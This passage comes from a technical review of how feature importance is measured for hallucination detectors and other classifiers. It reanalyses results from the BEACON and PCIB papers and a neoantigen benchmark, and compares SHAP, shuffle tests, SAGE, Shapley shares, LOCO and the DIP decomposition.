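Cluster entropy ranks first but has an AUROC of 0.2806 on its own. Bera and colleagues conclude from this contrast that interaction effects in the full model are essential.

Ranking the answers from low to high entropy instead gives 1 − 0.2806 = 0.7194. This is the same reversal as for Silma's hidden states. With about 1,140 answers in the test set, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the difference from chance is far too large to be luck.

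The figure is low because Bera and colleagues used each feature's raw value as the hallucination score, without training a classifier or choosing a direction. Their reported average precision confirms that hallucinations are the positive class. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.61, the share of answers that are hallucinated, while cluster entropy scores 0.5158. In this data, higher cluster entropy therefore goes with answers that are not hallucinated, so the raw score has the wrong sign. The sign doesn't affect trees, because they learn the direction of each split from the training data.

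With the sign corrected, cluster entropy is by far the best single signal in the comparison, followed by NLI semantic entropy at 0.5951. Cluster entropy also ranks first by gain, which needs no interaction to explain because the feature is strong alone. The paper's other example of this "apparent paradox" is NLI semantic entropy. It is listed in the text as the top-ranked feature with 11.6%, but the table gives that figure for cluster entropy.

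The correction also shrinks the benefit of combining signals. Bera and colleagues report an improvement of 0.2298 over the best single signal, calculated from their best run. The improvement over reversed cluster entropy is 0.093 when calculated from the five-seed average. Interactions between features may account for some of that, but so could the separate effects of 30 further features. A boosted model with one split per tree would help to distinguish these explanations, because it can only add up the effects of single features in log-odds. BEACON's trees have up to six levels, so they can also model interactions.

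Even the 0.093 figure comes from comparing a trained classifier with an untrained score. Bera and colleagues note that a model may consistently repeat the same wrong fact, so some hallucinations have very low entropy. If hallucinations were common at both very low and very high entropy, the raw score could have an AUROC near 0.5, while a classifier with two splits would find the pattern. Training a classifier on each feature alone would measure its standalone gain and account for both the sign and the shape of its relationship to hallucination.

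### Telling the benchmarks apart

More disagreement between samples unexpectedly goes with sound answers, possibly because the data mixes benchmarks. Hallucination rates range from 27% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. A feature that differs between benchmarks can therefore predict hallucination without measuring anything about the individual answer.

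The paper's counts sum to 6,017 answers, not the stated 7,617. On those counts, only 11% of all possible pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer come from the same benchmark, so the pooled AUROC mostly compares answers from different benchmarks. On the same counts, a classifier that output only the hallucination rate of each question's benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.78.

BEACON's classifier isn't given the benchmark as an input, and Bera and colleagues rescale each feature within each benchmark so that the averages match. But the rescaled values can still reveal the benchmark, because the entropy of five clustered samples can take only seven values. Suppose entropy has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in one benchmark, and a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in another. An entropy of zero then becomes −0.5 in the first and −2 in the second, so a tree can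 separate the two benchmarks.

Within single benchmarks, BEACON's AUROC ranges from 0.5405 on BoolQ to 0.7513 on TruthfulQA, always below the pooled 0.8123. Part of the gap may come from training on fewer answers. But if cluster entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 within every benchmark, a detector that includes it should do much better than 0.54 on BoolQ. Much of cluster entropy's strength, and perhaps much of its gain, probably comes from differences between benchmarks. Calculating AUROC only over pairs of answers from the same benchmark would show how much remains without those differences.

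### Why twelfth place proves little

Some of BEACON's features require the language model's token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The highest-ranked of these features is the mean logit margin, the average gap between the model's two highest token scores. It ranks twelfth, with 2.3% of the gain, and Bera and colleagues infer that a detector loses very little information without access to the probabilities.

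The features ranked twelfth to thirty-first are nearly tied. The top 15 features have 65.7% of the gain, which leaves 34.3% for the other 16. None of those can exceed the fifteenth feature's 2.1%, so each must have about that much. By the paper's count, 16 of the 31 features need model internals. Four of them are in the top 15 with a combined 8.8%, and the other twelve add about 26%. Together, these 16 features have about a third of the gain, although they supposedly contribute little.

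That third does not show that the detector needs them, either. XGBoost records gain in a model that has all the features, so gain cannot show how well the text-based features would do without the others. The gains could look similar whether the text-based features can replace the internal signals completely or not at all. Finding out requires removing all 16 features together and retraining. Bera and colleagues describe the resulting 15-feature detector but give no AUROC for it.

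Their closest evidence is a set of smaller detectors designed to need fewer requests:

| Features kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.7885 |
| 27, without the KL features (differences between token distributions) | 0.7845 |
| 24, also without the step-by-step reasoning features | 0.7792 |
| 10 core semantic features | 0.7655 |
| 4 features | 0.7795 |

The four features in the last row include both NLI-based entropies and the top embedding features, so all four appear to need only text. Removing the other 27, including everything that uses model internals, lowers performance by only 0.9 points. This result supports the paper's conclusion about access much better than the twelfth-place ranking does. It also contradicts the paper's conclusion that the features beyond semantic entropy are "essential, not redundant", at least for most of them.

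The uncertainty is considerable. A 95% interval for one run of the full detector extends from 0.7632 to 0.8251, and Bera and colleagues give no interval for the differences between detectors. The four-feature detector also scores almost exactly what the benchmark's name alone would achieve, so the small loss may not hold for a developer whose questions all come from one source. (The claim that it needs only five requests is doubtful too, since one of the NLI-based entropies uses 20 samples.)

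### PCIB: features made from other features

BEACON's features overlap because they summarize the same samples. In PCIB, the detector that Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested on 200 HaluBench answers, some features overlap because Bhatt calculated them from others. The basic version has five signals:

- uptake $U$, how much more likely the answer becomes when the language model sees the context
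- stress $S$, how much an NLI model's judgement of the answer's claims changes when they are reworded
- conflict $C$, how strongly reworded claims contradict the answer
- rationalization, how much the language model's explanations of a claim overlap
- a composite score, apparently of uptake, stress and conflict

The improved version adds three features. Entity-focused uptake is

$$U_{\text{entity}} = U \times \left(1 + 2 \cdot \frac{\text{entities}}{\text{tokens}}\right)$$

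where entities are names, numbers and technical terms. Context adherence is

$$A = \frac{1}{1+S} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\text{words in the context}}{200}\right)$$

and the falsifiability score is

$$F = C \times \bigl(1 + 0.1\,(n_{\text{definitive}} - n_{\text{hedge}})\bigr)$$

where the two counts are of words such as "definitely" and words such as "perhaps".

Each new feature is a parent signal multiplied by a new factor, which sometimes has no effect. When an answer has as many hedges as definitive words, $F = C$. For contexts of 200 words or more, $A$ depends only on stress. A tree splits on the order of values, so on such data it could make the same splits with $S$ as with $A$, much like with the exact copy in the two-signal classifier. For shorter contexts, $A$ depends mostly on length. Going from 200 words to 100 halves it, whereas stress can reduce it by at most half.

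Bhatt describes entity-focused uptake as weighting uptake towards entities, but the formula multiplies the uptake of the whole answer by its share of entities. The feature therefore cannot distinguish an answer in which the context made the names more likely from one in which it only made the words around them more likely. Bhatt regards high uptake as a sign of a factual answer, and many entities with low uptake as a sign of fabrication. It is therefore puzzling that, when uptake is positive, more entities raise the feature and make the answer look more factual. A classifier that has both versions of uptake can partly correct for this, because their ratio is the share of entities.

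### What removing uptake would measure

The random forest's AUROC rises from 0.8274 with the five basic signals to 0.8669 with all eight. This comparison is a valid removal study of the three new features as a group, with a joint drop of 3.95 points. The paper reports a gain of 4.95%, which matches neither the difference in points nor the relative increase of 4.8%.

Bhatt also states that entity-focused uptake is consistently the most important feature across models, but gives no importance values and doesn't name the method. No removal of a single feature tests the claim. Even if one did, uptake would remain in other columns, as these possible removals show:

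| Features removed before retraining | Where uptake remains | What the drop would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-focused uptake | Uptake, composite | Mainly the value of the share of entities |
| Uptake | Entity-focused uptake, composite | Whatever the other two fail to preserve |
| Both | Composite | Uptake beyond the composite, plus the share of entities |
| Both and the composite | Nowhere | Uptake in every form, plus the rest of the composite |

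The first two drops could both be close to zero even if the detector depended heavily on uptake. A large first drop would show that the share of entities helps, but not that it has to multiply uptake. To test whether the multiplication matters, Bhatt could replace entity-focused uptake with the share of entities as a separate feature. If the AUROC stayed at 0.8669, counting names and numbers would be enough.

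That is a realistic possibility on HaluBench. Volodichev and colleagues' word-frequency classifier did well on unfiltered HaluBench answers using only their wording, and two of the three new features depend partly on the answer's wording. Bhatt doesn't describe filtering the 200 answers.

### How certain a rise of four points is

Half of the 200 answers are hallucinated. Assuming each answer is tested once, the formula from the CrossHallu section gives standard errors of 2.9 points for the basic forest and 2.6 for the improved one. Both forests presumably classify the same answers, so their errors should be correlated. The standard error of the 3.95-point rise is 3.9 points if the errors are uncorrelated, 2.8 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.8 at 0.8. The rise exceeds two standard errors only if the correlation is at least 0.75. A correlation that high is plausible because the improved forest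 uses all the features of the basic one.

Bhatt doesn't describe how the 200 answers were divided between training and testing. If the separate test set had only 40 answers, these standard errors would more than double. The new features also improve the scores of three other kinds of model, by 3.0 points for the neural network, 4.2 for an ensemble and 9.1 for gradient boosting. But all four models use the same 200 answers, so chance in that sample could raise all four scores. The gradient-boosting gain looks especially fragile, because another table in the paper reports 0.8224 for a gradient-boosting version of PCIB, which is much closer to the improved score than the 0.7630 used as the baseline.

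### The claims each paper can make

BEACON's best evidence that a detector can do without model internals is its four-feature version, which scores only about one AUROC point below the version with all 31 features. That result comes from a mixture of seven benchmarks, with answers from one language model. Cluster entropy alone is also a strong signal once its sign is corrected, though perhaps because it helps to identify the benchmark. The paper does not show that interactions are essential.

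The evidence for PCIB supports the three new features as a group. Adding them improved all four kinds of model on these 200 answers, and the random forest's improvement is probably real if its errors before and after are as closely correlated as one would expect. Bhatt's results don't show which of the three features caused the improvement.

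## A shuffled-label test when SHAP and ablation disagree

The TPA study ranked single features by SHAP but removed whole sources in its ablation. González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, applied both methods to the same columns and got opposite answers about which column matters most. The benchmark is about cancer vaccines rather than hallucination, but it includes a test for SHAP values that look too large. The test scrambles a column, retrains the classifier, and checks whether the column's SHAP values shrink.

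### The peptides and their seven columns

Cells cut their proteins into short fragments called peptides, and HLA molecules display some of these on the cell surface. If a mutation in a tumour alters a peptide, the immune system may recognize the peptide as foreign and attack the cell. HLA molecules come in many variants, called alleles, which display different peptides. Only some altered peptides provoke an immune response, and a cancer vaccine needs those.

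In *Unraveling tumor specific neoantigen immunogenicity prediction*, Nibeyro, Baronetto and colleagues (2023) collected 199 altered peptides that bind to an HLA molecule in laboratory tests. Of these, 129 provoked an immune response and 70 did not. González trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups using seven columns: the HLA allele (31 values), the gene the peptide comes from (173 values), the tumour type (16 values), and four columns on the peptide's length and the position of the mutation.

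The benchmark has twelve classifier families with five settings each, and González chose among the settings using data separate from the test data. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of peptide, so chance is 0.5.

| Classifier | Gene, % of SHAP | HLA, % of SHAP | Score, all columns | Score without gene | Score without gene and HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
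| Linear discriminant analysis | 81.7 | 8.4 | 0.760 | 0.713 | 0.649 |
| Neural network | 71.8 | 13.0 | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.521 |
| Support vector machine | 70.7 | 12.7 | 0.733 | 0.713 | 0.664 |
| Linear model, stochastic gradient descent | 69.1 | 13.5 | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression | 68.7 | 14.3 | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.652 |
| Decision tree | 0.0 | 59.7 | 0.715 | 0.701 | 0.619 |
| Random forest | 2.1 | 48.2 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.666 |
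| Extremely randomized trees | 1.5 | 48.0 | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.684 |
| AdaBoost | 3.7 | 47.9 | 0.729 | 0.737 | 0.542 |
| XGBoost | 0.0 | 39.6 | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.659 |
| LightGBM | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.650 |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.4 | 23.2 | 0.633 | 0.622 | 0.586 |

The first five families learn a separate weight for every gene and allele, and in all of them gene accounts for more than two thirds of the total mean absolute SHAP value. In the six tree-based families, gene accounts for almost none of the total, and HLA has the largest share.

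Retraining without gene lowers the average score only slightly, from 0.719 to 0.714. Removing HLA as well lowers it to 0.629, and the score falls for every family. With HLA as the only column, the average is 0.686.

The result for linear discriminant analysis is less clear-cut than the average. Its score drops by 0.047 without gene, and it is no longer the best classifier. Seven more errors among the 70 non-immunogenic peptides would lower the score about as much, so the drop could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that gene is useless to that model. No version keeps gene and removes only HLA, so the 0.085 drop for HLA is measured from the six columns left after removing gene, not from all seven.

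### How gene names attract attribution

According to González, a column can strongly affect a fitted model's output and still be removable. With 173 genes for 199 peptides, most gene weights are estimated from a single peptide. Changing the gene then changes the prediction, whether or not the weight reflects anything real.

Gene could have helped little on the test set, because most genes occur only once. TP53 occurs six times, GAS7 and KRAS three times each, and no other gene more than twice, so 17 genes occur twice and 153 occur once. When a peptide with one of those 153 genes is in the test set, its gene is missing from the training data, and the classifier has learned nothing about it. Gene can therefore improve the test predictions of at most 46 peptides. For the SHAP analysis, however, González trained each model on all 199 peptides and explained its predictions for the same 199, so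 every gene has a weight fitted to the outcomes of the peptides the model is predicting.

Scaling probably made this worse. González standardized the features for these five families, apparently including the yes-or-no column for each gene and allele. Standardizing divides a column by its standard deviation, which is 0.07 for a gene that occurs once and 0.49 for the most common allele, which has 80 peptides. Having the rare gene then shifts its column by 14 units, compared with 2 for the common allele. If the model penalizes squared weights, the penalty for the same change in output is about 48 times smaller through the rare gene. For nearest neighbours, González left the yes-or-no columns unscaled, and gene's share is only 20.4%.

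Minimum leaf sizes kept nearly all the gene columns from ever producing a split, so their near-zero shares in the tree models don't show that trees can detect a useless column. The random forest and the extremely randomized trees required at least three peptides in every leaf, so only three of the 173 gene columns could produce a split. The decision tree required five, so only TP53 could. The LightGBM model that González explained required ten, so none could.

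Trees without such limits can behave much like the linear models. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic and included the passenger's ID number. The ID received sizable SHAP values although it has no bearing on survival. A tree can exploit a numeric ID more easily than a gene name, because it can split the range anywhere and some split will separate survivors from victims by chance. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found in simulations that SHAP's bias towards uninformative features grows with tree depth.

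### Shuffling the names

González's control measures how much attribution a column gets when it contains no information. The "labels" it shuffles are the category names, such as TP53, not the outcomes. For each family, the procedure is:

1. Train the classifier on the real data and calculate each column's share of the total mean absolute SHAP value.
2. Shuffle the entries of the gene, HLA and tumour columns among the peptides. Every name keeps its frequency but loses its connection to the outcome.
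3. Train the classifier again on the shuffled data and recalculate the shares.
4. Do this for five shuffles, and divide the real share by the average shuffled share.

Earlier tests shuffled the outcomes instead. *Permutation importance* (2010) did so to correct the bias of random forests toward columns with many categories, and *LLpowershap* (2024) describes a SHAP version that retrains the model after each shuffle. Shuffling only chosen columns comes closer to testing whether one suspicious column is useful, because it leaves the real signal in the others, while shuffling outcomes makes every feature meaningless at once.

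Gene fails the test because the scrambled column gets essentially all the attribution that the real one did. The ratio is 1.00 for logistic regression, 1.04 for linear discriminant analysis, 0.98 for the model trained by stochastic gradient descent, 1.01 for the neural network and 0.95 for nearest neighbours.

The support vector machine is an exception, at 1.45. González draws no conclusion from it because its shuffled runs vary implausibly little. The low variation is a reason to check the runs for a fault, but if there is none, it makes the 1.45 more convincing. Removing gene lowers this model's score by 0.020, equivalent to about three non-immunogenic peptides, which is inconclusive.

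HLA passes in all six tree-based families, with ratios from 2.31 for LightGBM to 4.30 for AdaBoost. The ablation results are consistent with this, since removing HLA after gene lowers these families' scores by 0.085 on average.

### A real signal that fails the test

In the five families with a weight per category, HLA's ratio averages 1.03, so it does no better than gene there. Yet removing HLA causes an average drop of 0.096 in these families, slightly more than in the trees. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't show that a column is uninformative, because 31 weights can move predictions as far when fitted to noise as when fitted to a real pattern.

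Comparing shares can also mislead, because shares must sum to 100%. Suppose HLA has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.06 and length has 0.04, so HLA's share is 60%. After shuffling, HLA falls to 0.02 and length stays at 0.04. HLA's value has fallen by a factor of 3, but its share has fallen only to 33%, a factor of 1.8. Length's share has risen from 40% to 67%, which makes length look more important even though its value has not changed.

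The ratio of real to shuffled share can't rise far above 1 for a dominant column. Gene's shuffled share in linear discriminant analysis is about 79%, so even a real share of 100% would give a ratio of only 1.27. Comparing SHAP values instead of shares avoids this ceiling. González also shuffled all three categorical columns together, so HLA's reference value comes from a model in which gene and tumour type are noise too. Shuffling HLA alone, in a model without the gene column, would test HLA more fairly.

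Five shuffles give a coarse reference. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the p-value as $(b+1)/(w+1)$, where $w$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one. With five shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, when the real value is above all five shuffled ones. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles.

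Even a perfect score on this test doesn't answer the earlier questions about credit. Two copies of a real signal can both pass, although the developer could remove either one. The test also doesn't measure interaction or show why removal drops can sum to less than the combined gain. In González's averages without gene, HLA alone gains 0.186 over chance, the other five columns alone gain 0.129, and all six together gain 0.214. The removal drops, 0.085 for HLA and 0.028 for the other five, sum to about half of the combined gain.

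### Other corrections

Calculating SHAP on held-out data takes less compute than repeated retraining, and it should work well for gene names, since an unseen name has no fitted weight. It works less well for numeric codes. On the Titanic data, Loecher found that held-out SHAP values still assigned importance to the passenger ID. Multiplying each value by the outcome before averaging removed this spurious importance, because contributions unrelated to survival then cancel.

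The gains in simulations are modest. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, generated data with five informative and 45 uninformative features and measured how often an informative feature outranked an uninformative one. This happened 82% of the time with ordinary SHAP, 85% with held-out SHAP, and 83% with their own method, which adds two imaginary examples of unknown outcome to the trees' leaves and uses the smallest SHAP value that could result. These figures are averages over only five repetitions.

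González seems to overstate when suggesting that the problem can't arise if the developer replaces each category with its rate of positive outcomes in the training data. If a gene occurs only once, its rate is the outcome of the one peptide with that gene, so the new column gives the model the answer during training unless the software smooths the rates or leaves that peptide out of the calculation.

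### An illustration with hallucination data

In a hallucination classifier, a source-document code could act like the gene column. How often each code repeats depends on the dataset. *RAGTruth* (2024) has six answers for each of its 2,965 sources, close to the number of peptides per HLA allele. The financial questions in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) average four per document. A request number would be an even more extreme case than gene because it is unique to each answer.

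Suppose a developer has 1,200 answers about 300 documents and adds three columns to a detector based on token probabilities. All the numbers here are invented.

| Column | Mean absolute SHAP, real | Mean absolute SHAP, shuffled | AUROC drop, random split | AUROC drop, split by document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request number | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Document code | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Topic code (8 topics) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

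The request number repeats the gene result: large SHAP values, all from fitting noise.

The document code passes the shuffle test because answers about a difficult document tend to be wrong together. It also has a real removal drop, because a random split puts answers about the same document in both training and test data. But the code doesn't help the detector on new documents, and only the split by document reveals this. Such leaks are common enough to matter. Splitting at random inflated AUROC by up to 0.03 in *Confidently Wrong*, and a split by answer affected more than 92% of the known questions in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026).

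The topic code may well be a real predictor of errors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) notes that a question's domain alone gives a rough guess of whether the model will answer correctly. The code's removal drop is zero here because token probabilities are also lower on difficult topics, so the detector doesn't need the code.

If all answers about a document share a topic, the developer should shuffle topics between whole documents. Shuffling them between single answers would give different topics to answers about the same document, which tend to be right or wrong together. The shuffled columns would then get too little attribution, and the SHAP value of even a meaningless topic code could look higher than chance would produce.

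## Two proposed repairs: Shapley shares and splitting the removal drop

In González's benchmark, the removal drops added up to about half of the columns' combined gain, and shuffling the category names couldn't show why. Researchers have proposed two ways to deal with such gaps. One divides the total performance with Shapley's formula, so the shares always sum to the total. The other keeps the removal drop and splits it into what the group achieves alone, what interaction adds, and what dependence adds or takes away.

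### Dividing up the performance

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies Shapley's formula to the errors of a fitted model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the score of a subset as

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)]$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error, $Y$ is the label, and $f_S$ is the classifier's expected output given only the features in $S$. The score is the fall in loss when those features become known. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of this score, which sum to the classifier's total improvement over always predicting its average output.

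Mean absolute SHAP values ignore the labels, so they can be large even for a feature that makes the detector worse. Suppose the earlier length-based detector outputs a hallucination score of 0.7 for long answers and 0.3 for short ones, on test data where half of the answers are long, half are hallucinated, and the two are unrelated. Length has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.2. Without length, the detector outputs 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. With length, the error is 0.09 for half of the answers and 0.49 for the rest, an average of 0.29. The SAGE value of length is therefore 0.25 − 0.29 = −0.04.

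Like SHAP, SAGE uses a single trained model. Covert and colleagues estimate the values by adding features in random orders and filling in the missing ones from other examples. They stop when the largest standard error is a small fraction of the range of the estimates, such as 1%. Computing the same values by applying SHAP to each example's loss took them 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

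To test the method, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features from each of five datasets, and checked how well the summed importance of the features in a subset predicted the model's performance. On credit data the correlation was 0.96 for SAGE and 0.26 for removal drops. On images of handwritten digits it was 0.49 for SAGE and −0.45 for removal drops, since removing one pixel hardly changes the performance of a retrained model. But the correlation for permutation importance was within 0.003 of SAGE's on all five datasets. The test is therefore good evidence against adding up removal drops when there are many features, but it gives hardly any reason to prefer SAGE to permutation importance.

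SAGE's definition gives exact copies of a signal equal credit, but its software can give different results. The software uses the same shortcut for missing values as most SHAP software, so a copy that the model ignores gets no credit. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut makes the results reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

### Feature groups as players

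*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) treats each predefined group of features as a single player in the Shapley game. The paper uses this method to explain single predictions, but the formula works for any score, and with AUROC it gives the Shapley values calculated for CrossHallu. Putting 50 features in five groups reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

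They suggest grouping features by type or by statistical dependence, and say that there is no gold standard. The features of a hallucination detector are usually grouped by type, into attention, probability and hidden-state features. Grouping by dependence might instead put an answer's lowest token probability in the same group as an attention feature that tends to vary with it.

A group's value equals the sum of its features' values if the groups are independent and the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per group. Otherwise the two can differ, as they did for the three-feature effect in the TPA example. In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues found that the difference grew with the correlation between features in linear models. (They also report a large difference for a model with independent features and interactions only between pairs from different groups.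 That can't follow from the definitions, because each member of such a pair gets half of the joint effect either way, so sampling error or a fault in the code seems more likely.)

The case for Shapley shares is that they take every subset into account, give copies equal credit where removal drops would give them all zero, and add up exactly to the total.

### A duplicate changes everyone's share

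Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show what this exact total costs. Suppose a classifier has signals A and B, and someone adds C, an exact copy of B. The predictions stay the same. But A used to come first in half of the orders, and now it comes first in only a third of them. In the other two thirds, B's information is already there when A arrives. A's Shapley value therefore changes from

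$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{(gain alone)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{(gain after B)} \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{(gain alone)} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{(gain after B)}$$

The difference is one sixth of the interaction term $m(\{A,B\})$. For the AND classifier, that term is positive when the metric is accuracy, so copying B raises A's value from 0.125 to 0.167. The term is negative when the metric is AUROC, so copying B lowers A's value from 0.25 to 0.222.

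The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. These are the Shapley values of the Phi4-mini detector in AUROC points, before and after entering the hidden states twice, on the assumption that the copy changes none of the subset scores:

| Group | Entered once | Hidden states entered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 10.9 | 14.7 (7.36 for each copy) |
| Probabilities | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Attention | 7.4 | 5.3 |
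| Total | 27.6 | 27.6 |

The hidden states' share of the total rises from 39% to 53%, although the detector has not improved. Each copy now ranks below the probabilities, so a bar chart with one bar per entry would put the probabilities first.

A researcher who treats early and late layers as two groups, or BEACON's two NLI-based entropies as two signals, is in effect entering nearly the same group twice, which affects every other group's share.

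Treating copies as one player restores the original values exactly, which is a good argument for predefined groups. It works less well for near-copies, because someone has to decide how similar two signals must be before they count as one player.

Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to count only orders in which a cause comes before its effects. This would suit PCIB because Bhatt calculated entity-focused uptake from uptake, so uptake would always come first. A pure copy then gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues say the other features also return to their original values, but this depends on which orders remain. If B must come before its copy C and all such orders count equally, the orders are ABC, BAC and BCA. A still comes first in only one of the three, so it doesn't return to its original value unless C must also come after A.

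They also object that this shortcut for missing values creates impossible rows. Such rows are almost certain to appear when one feature is the product of others, as PCIB's falsifiability score is.

### Should poor detectors count?

LOCO ("leave one covariate out") is the removal drop measured with squared error. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO*, point out that a Shapley value under squared error is a weighted average of LOCO values over all the smaller models. They ask why anyone should care about most of those models, which predict badly. For Phi4-mini's hidden states, 7.9 of the 10.9 points come from the orders in which hidden states are added first. Those orders compare a detector that has only hidden states with one that has no features, and no developer is choosing between those two.

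They also doubt that importance should add up, since it is natural for the parts not to sum to the whole when features interact. A LOCO value has a plain meaning, the increase in error from removing the feature, but it is hard to say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, or whether a feature with ten times the value is ten times as important.

Dependence causes problems for both measures. Suppose the outcome is $\beta X_1$ plus noise and the other $d - 1$ features are copies of $X_1$, each with variance 1. LOCO is zero for every feature, and the Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$. With 100 features, $X_1$ gets 1% of the credit, even though it is the only feature in the formula. Now suppose the features are still copies, but the outcome is $\gamma(X_2 + \dots + X_d)$ plus noise, which leaves out $X_1$. Verdinelli and Wasserman give $X_1$ a Shapley value of $\gamma^2 d^2$, which can't be right, because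 $d$ equal shares of that size would exceed the variance to be divided. An equal split gives $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$, which still supports their point that Shapley values can credit an unused feature. With ten features and $\gamma = 1$, $X_1$ gets 8.1 of 81 units.

More recent papers take up the same criticisms. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that giving credit to irrelevant features undermines Shapley values as a way to select features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) focuses on LOCO and a related measure, and uses Shapley values only as a benchmark in its simulations.

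Defenders of Shapley values reply that LOCO handles copied features worse. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Williamson and Feng, who note that when two collinear features each predict the outcome, earlier measures would give both zero, while Shapley's formula would give both the same positive value. A user may also want an unused feature to get credit. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and colleagues on proxies, of which redlining is the classic case. An auditor who suspects that a model discriminates through a stand-in for race wants to see the information that the stand-in carries, whichever column the model's formula uses.

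The objection about irrelevant features is also somewhat weaker when the copies are exact, since no data could then show which copy the outcome depends on. Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that the importance of such a feature can't be estimated, and that the right answer is a matter of opinion. They still recommend LOCO for general use, divided by the variance of the part of the feature that the others can't predict. They also see value in looking at smaller models, and suggest changing Shapley's weights to favour models that predict well and whose features are unrelated to the one being assessed.

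For hallucination detectors, the objection about poor models seems to me strongest when the developer already has all the signals. It is weaker when some signals may be unavailable, as when a commercial service withholds token probabilities, because the average then covers subsets the detector might have to use. But Shapley's formula assumes that all orders are equally likely, so a developer who knows which signals a service withholds would do better to look up the score for the subset that remains.

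Verdinelli and Wasserman also suggest a simpler method for correlated features. It starts with one feature, adds the others in order of their correlation with it, and plots the LOCO value of the growing group. A sharp rise means that the model could use the later features in place of the first. For Phi4-mini, removing hidden states alone lowers AUROC by 0.7 points, while removing hidden states and attention together lowers it by 11.5.

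### Splitting a removal drop

The DIP decomposition ("disentangling interactions and dependencies") by König and colleagues explains why a removal drop is 0.7 points, which the figure alone does not show. It requires squared error and describes the best possible classifier for each set of features.

Let $J$ be the group of interest and $R$ all the other features. As before, $E[Y \mid X]$ is the probability of hallucination given all the features. For simplicity, let $v(S)$ now be the gain over having no features, which is the variance of the best prediction from $S$.

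Approximate the probability as closely as possible by a constant plus a function of $J$ alone and a function of $R$ alone, and call what is left over $h$:

$$E[Y \mid X] = c + g_J(X_J) + g_R(X_R) + h(X)$$

The remainder $h$ is the pure interaction. It averages to zero for every value of $X_J$, because otherwise one could add that average to $g_J$ and get a closer fit. The same holds for $X_R$. So $h$ doesn't help a classifier that has only one side, and it is uncorrelated with both $g_J$ and $g_R$. With all the features, the gain is

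$$v(J \cup R) = \mathrm{Var}(g_J) + \mathrm{Var}(g_R) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_J, g_R) + \mathrm{Var}(h)$$

A classifier that has only $J$ can use $g_J$ directly, and it can also guess $g_R$ as far as the two sides are related. Its best prediction is $c + g_J + E[g_R \mid X_J]$, with a gain of

$$v(J) = \mathrm{Var}(g_J) + \mathrm{Var}(E[g_R \mid X_J]) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_J, g_R)$$

and $v(R)$ has the same form with $J$ and $R$ exchanged. Subtracting both from the joint gain cancels the variances of $g_J$ and $g_R$ and leaves

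$$v(J \cup R) - v(J) - v(R) = \mathrm{Var}(h) - D$$

$$D = \mathrm{Var}(E[g_R \mid X_J]) + \mathrm{Var}(E[g_J \mid X_R]) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_J, g_R)$$

Since the removal drop of $J$ is $v(J \cup R) - v(R)$, it follows that

$$\text{removal drop of } J = v(J) + \mathrm{Var}(h) - D$$

The drop is the standalone gain, plus an interaction part that can't be negative, minus a dependence part, $D$, that can have either sign. The two variances in $D$ measure how well each side can predict the other's contribution, and they always reduce the drop. The covariance is negative when one contribution tends to be high while the other is low. In the exam example, where students who skipped the homework went to the review session, the variances sum to 1.25 and the covariance term is −2. So $D$ is −0.75, which is why attendance had a removal drop of 0.75 despite having no standalone gain.

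A developer can estimate the parts by training four classifiers: the full one, one with only $J$, one with only $R$, and an additive one in which no component uses features from both $J$ and $R$. The interaction part is the gap in test error between the additive and full classifiers, and the dependence part follows by subtraction. The additive classifier has to add its components as probabilities, because adding them in log-odds, as logistic regression does, would miss the interaction that appears on the probability scale in the log-odds example for the AND rule.

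### A drop with two hidden parts

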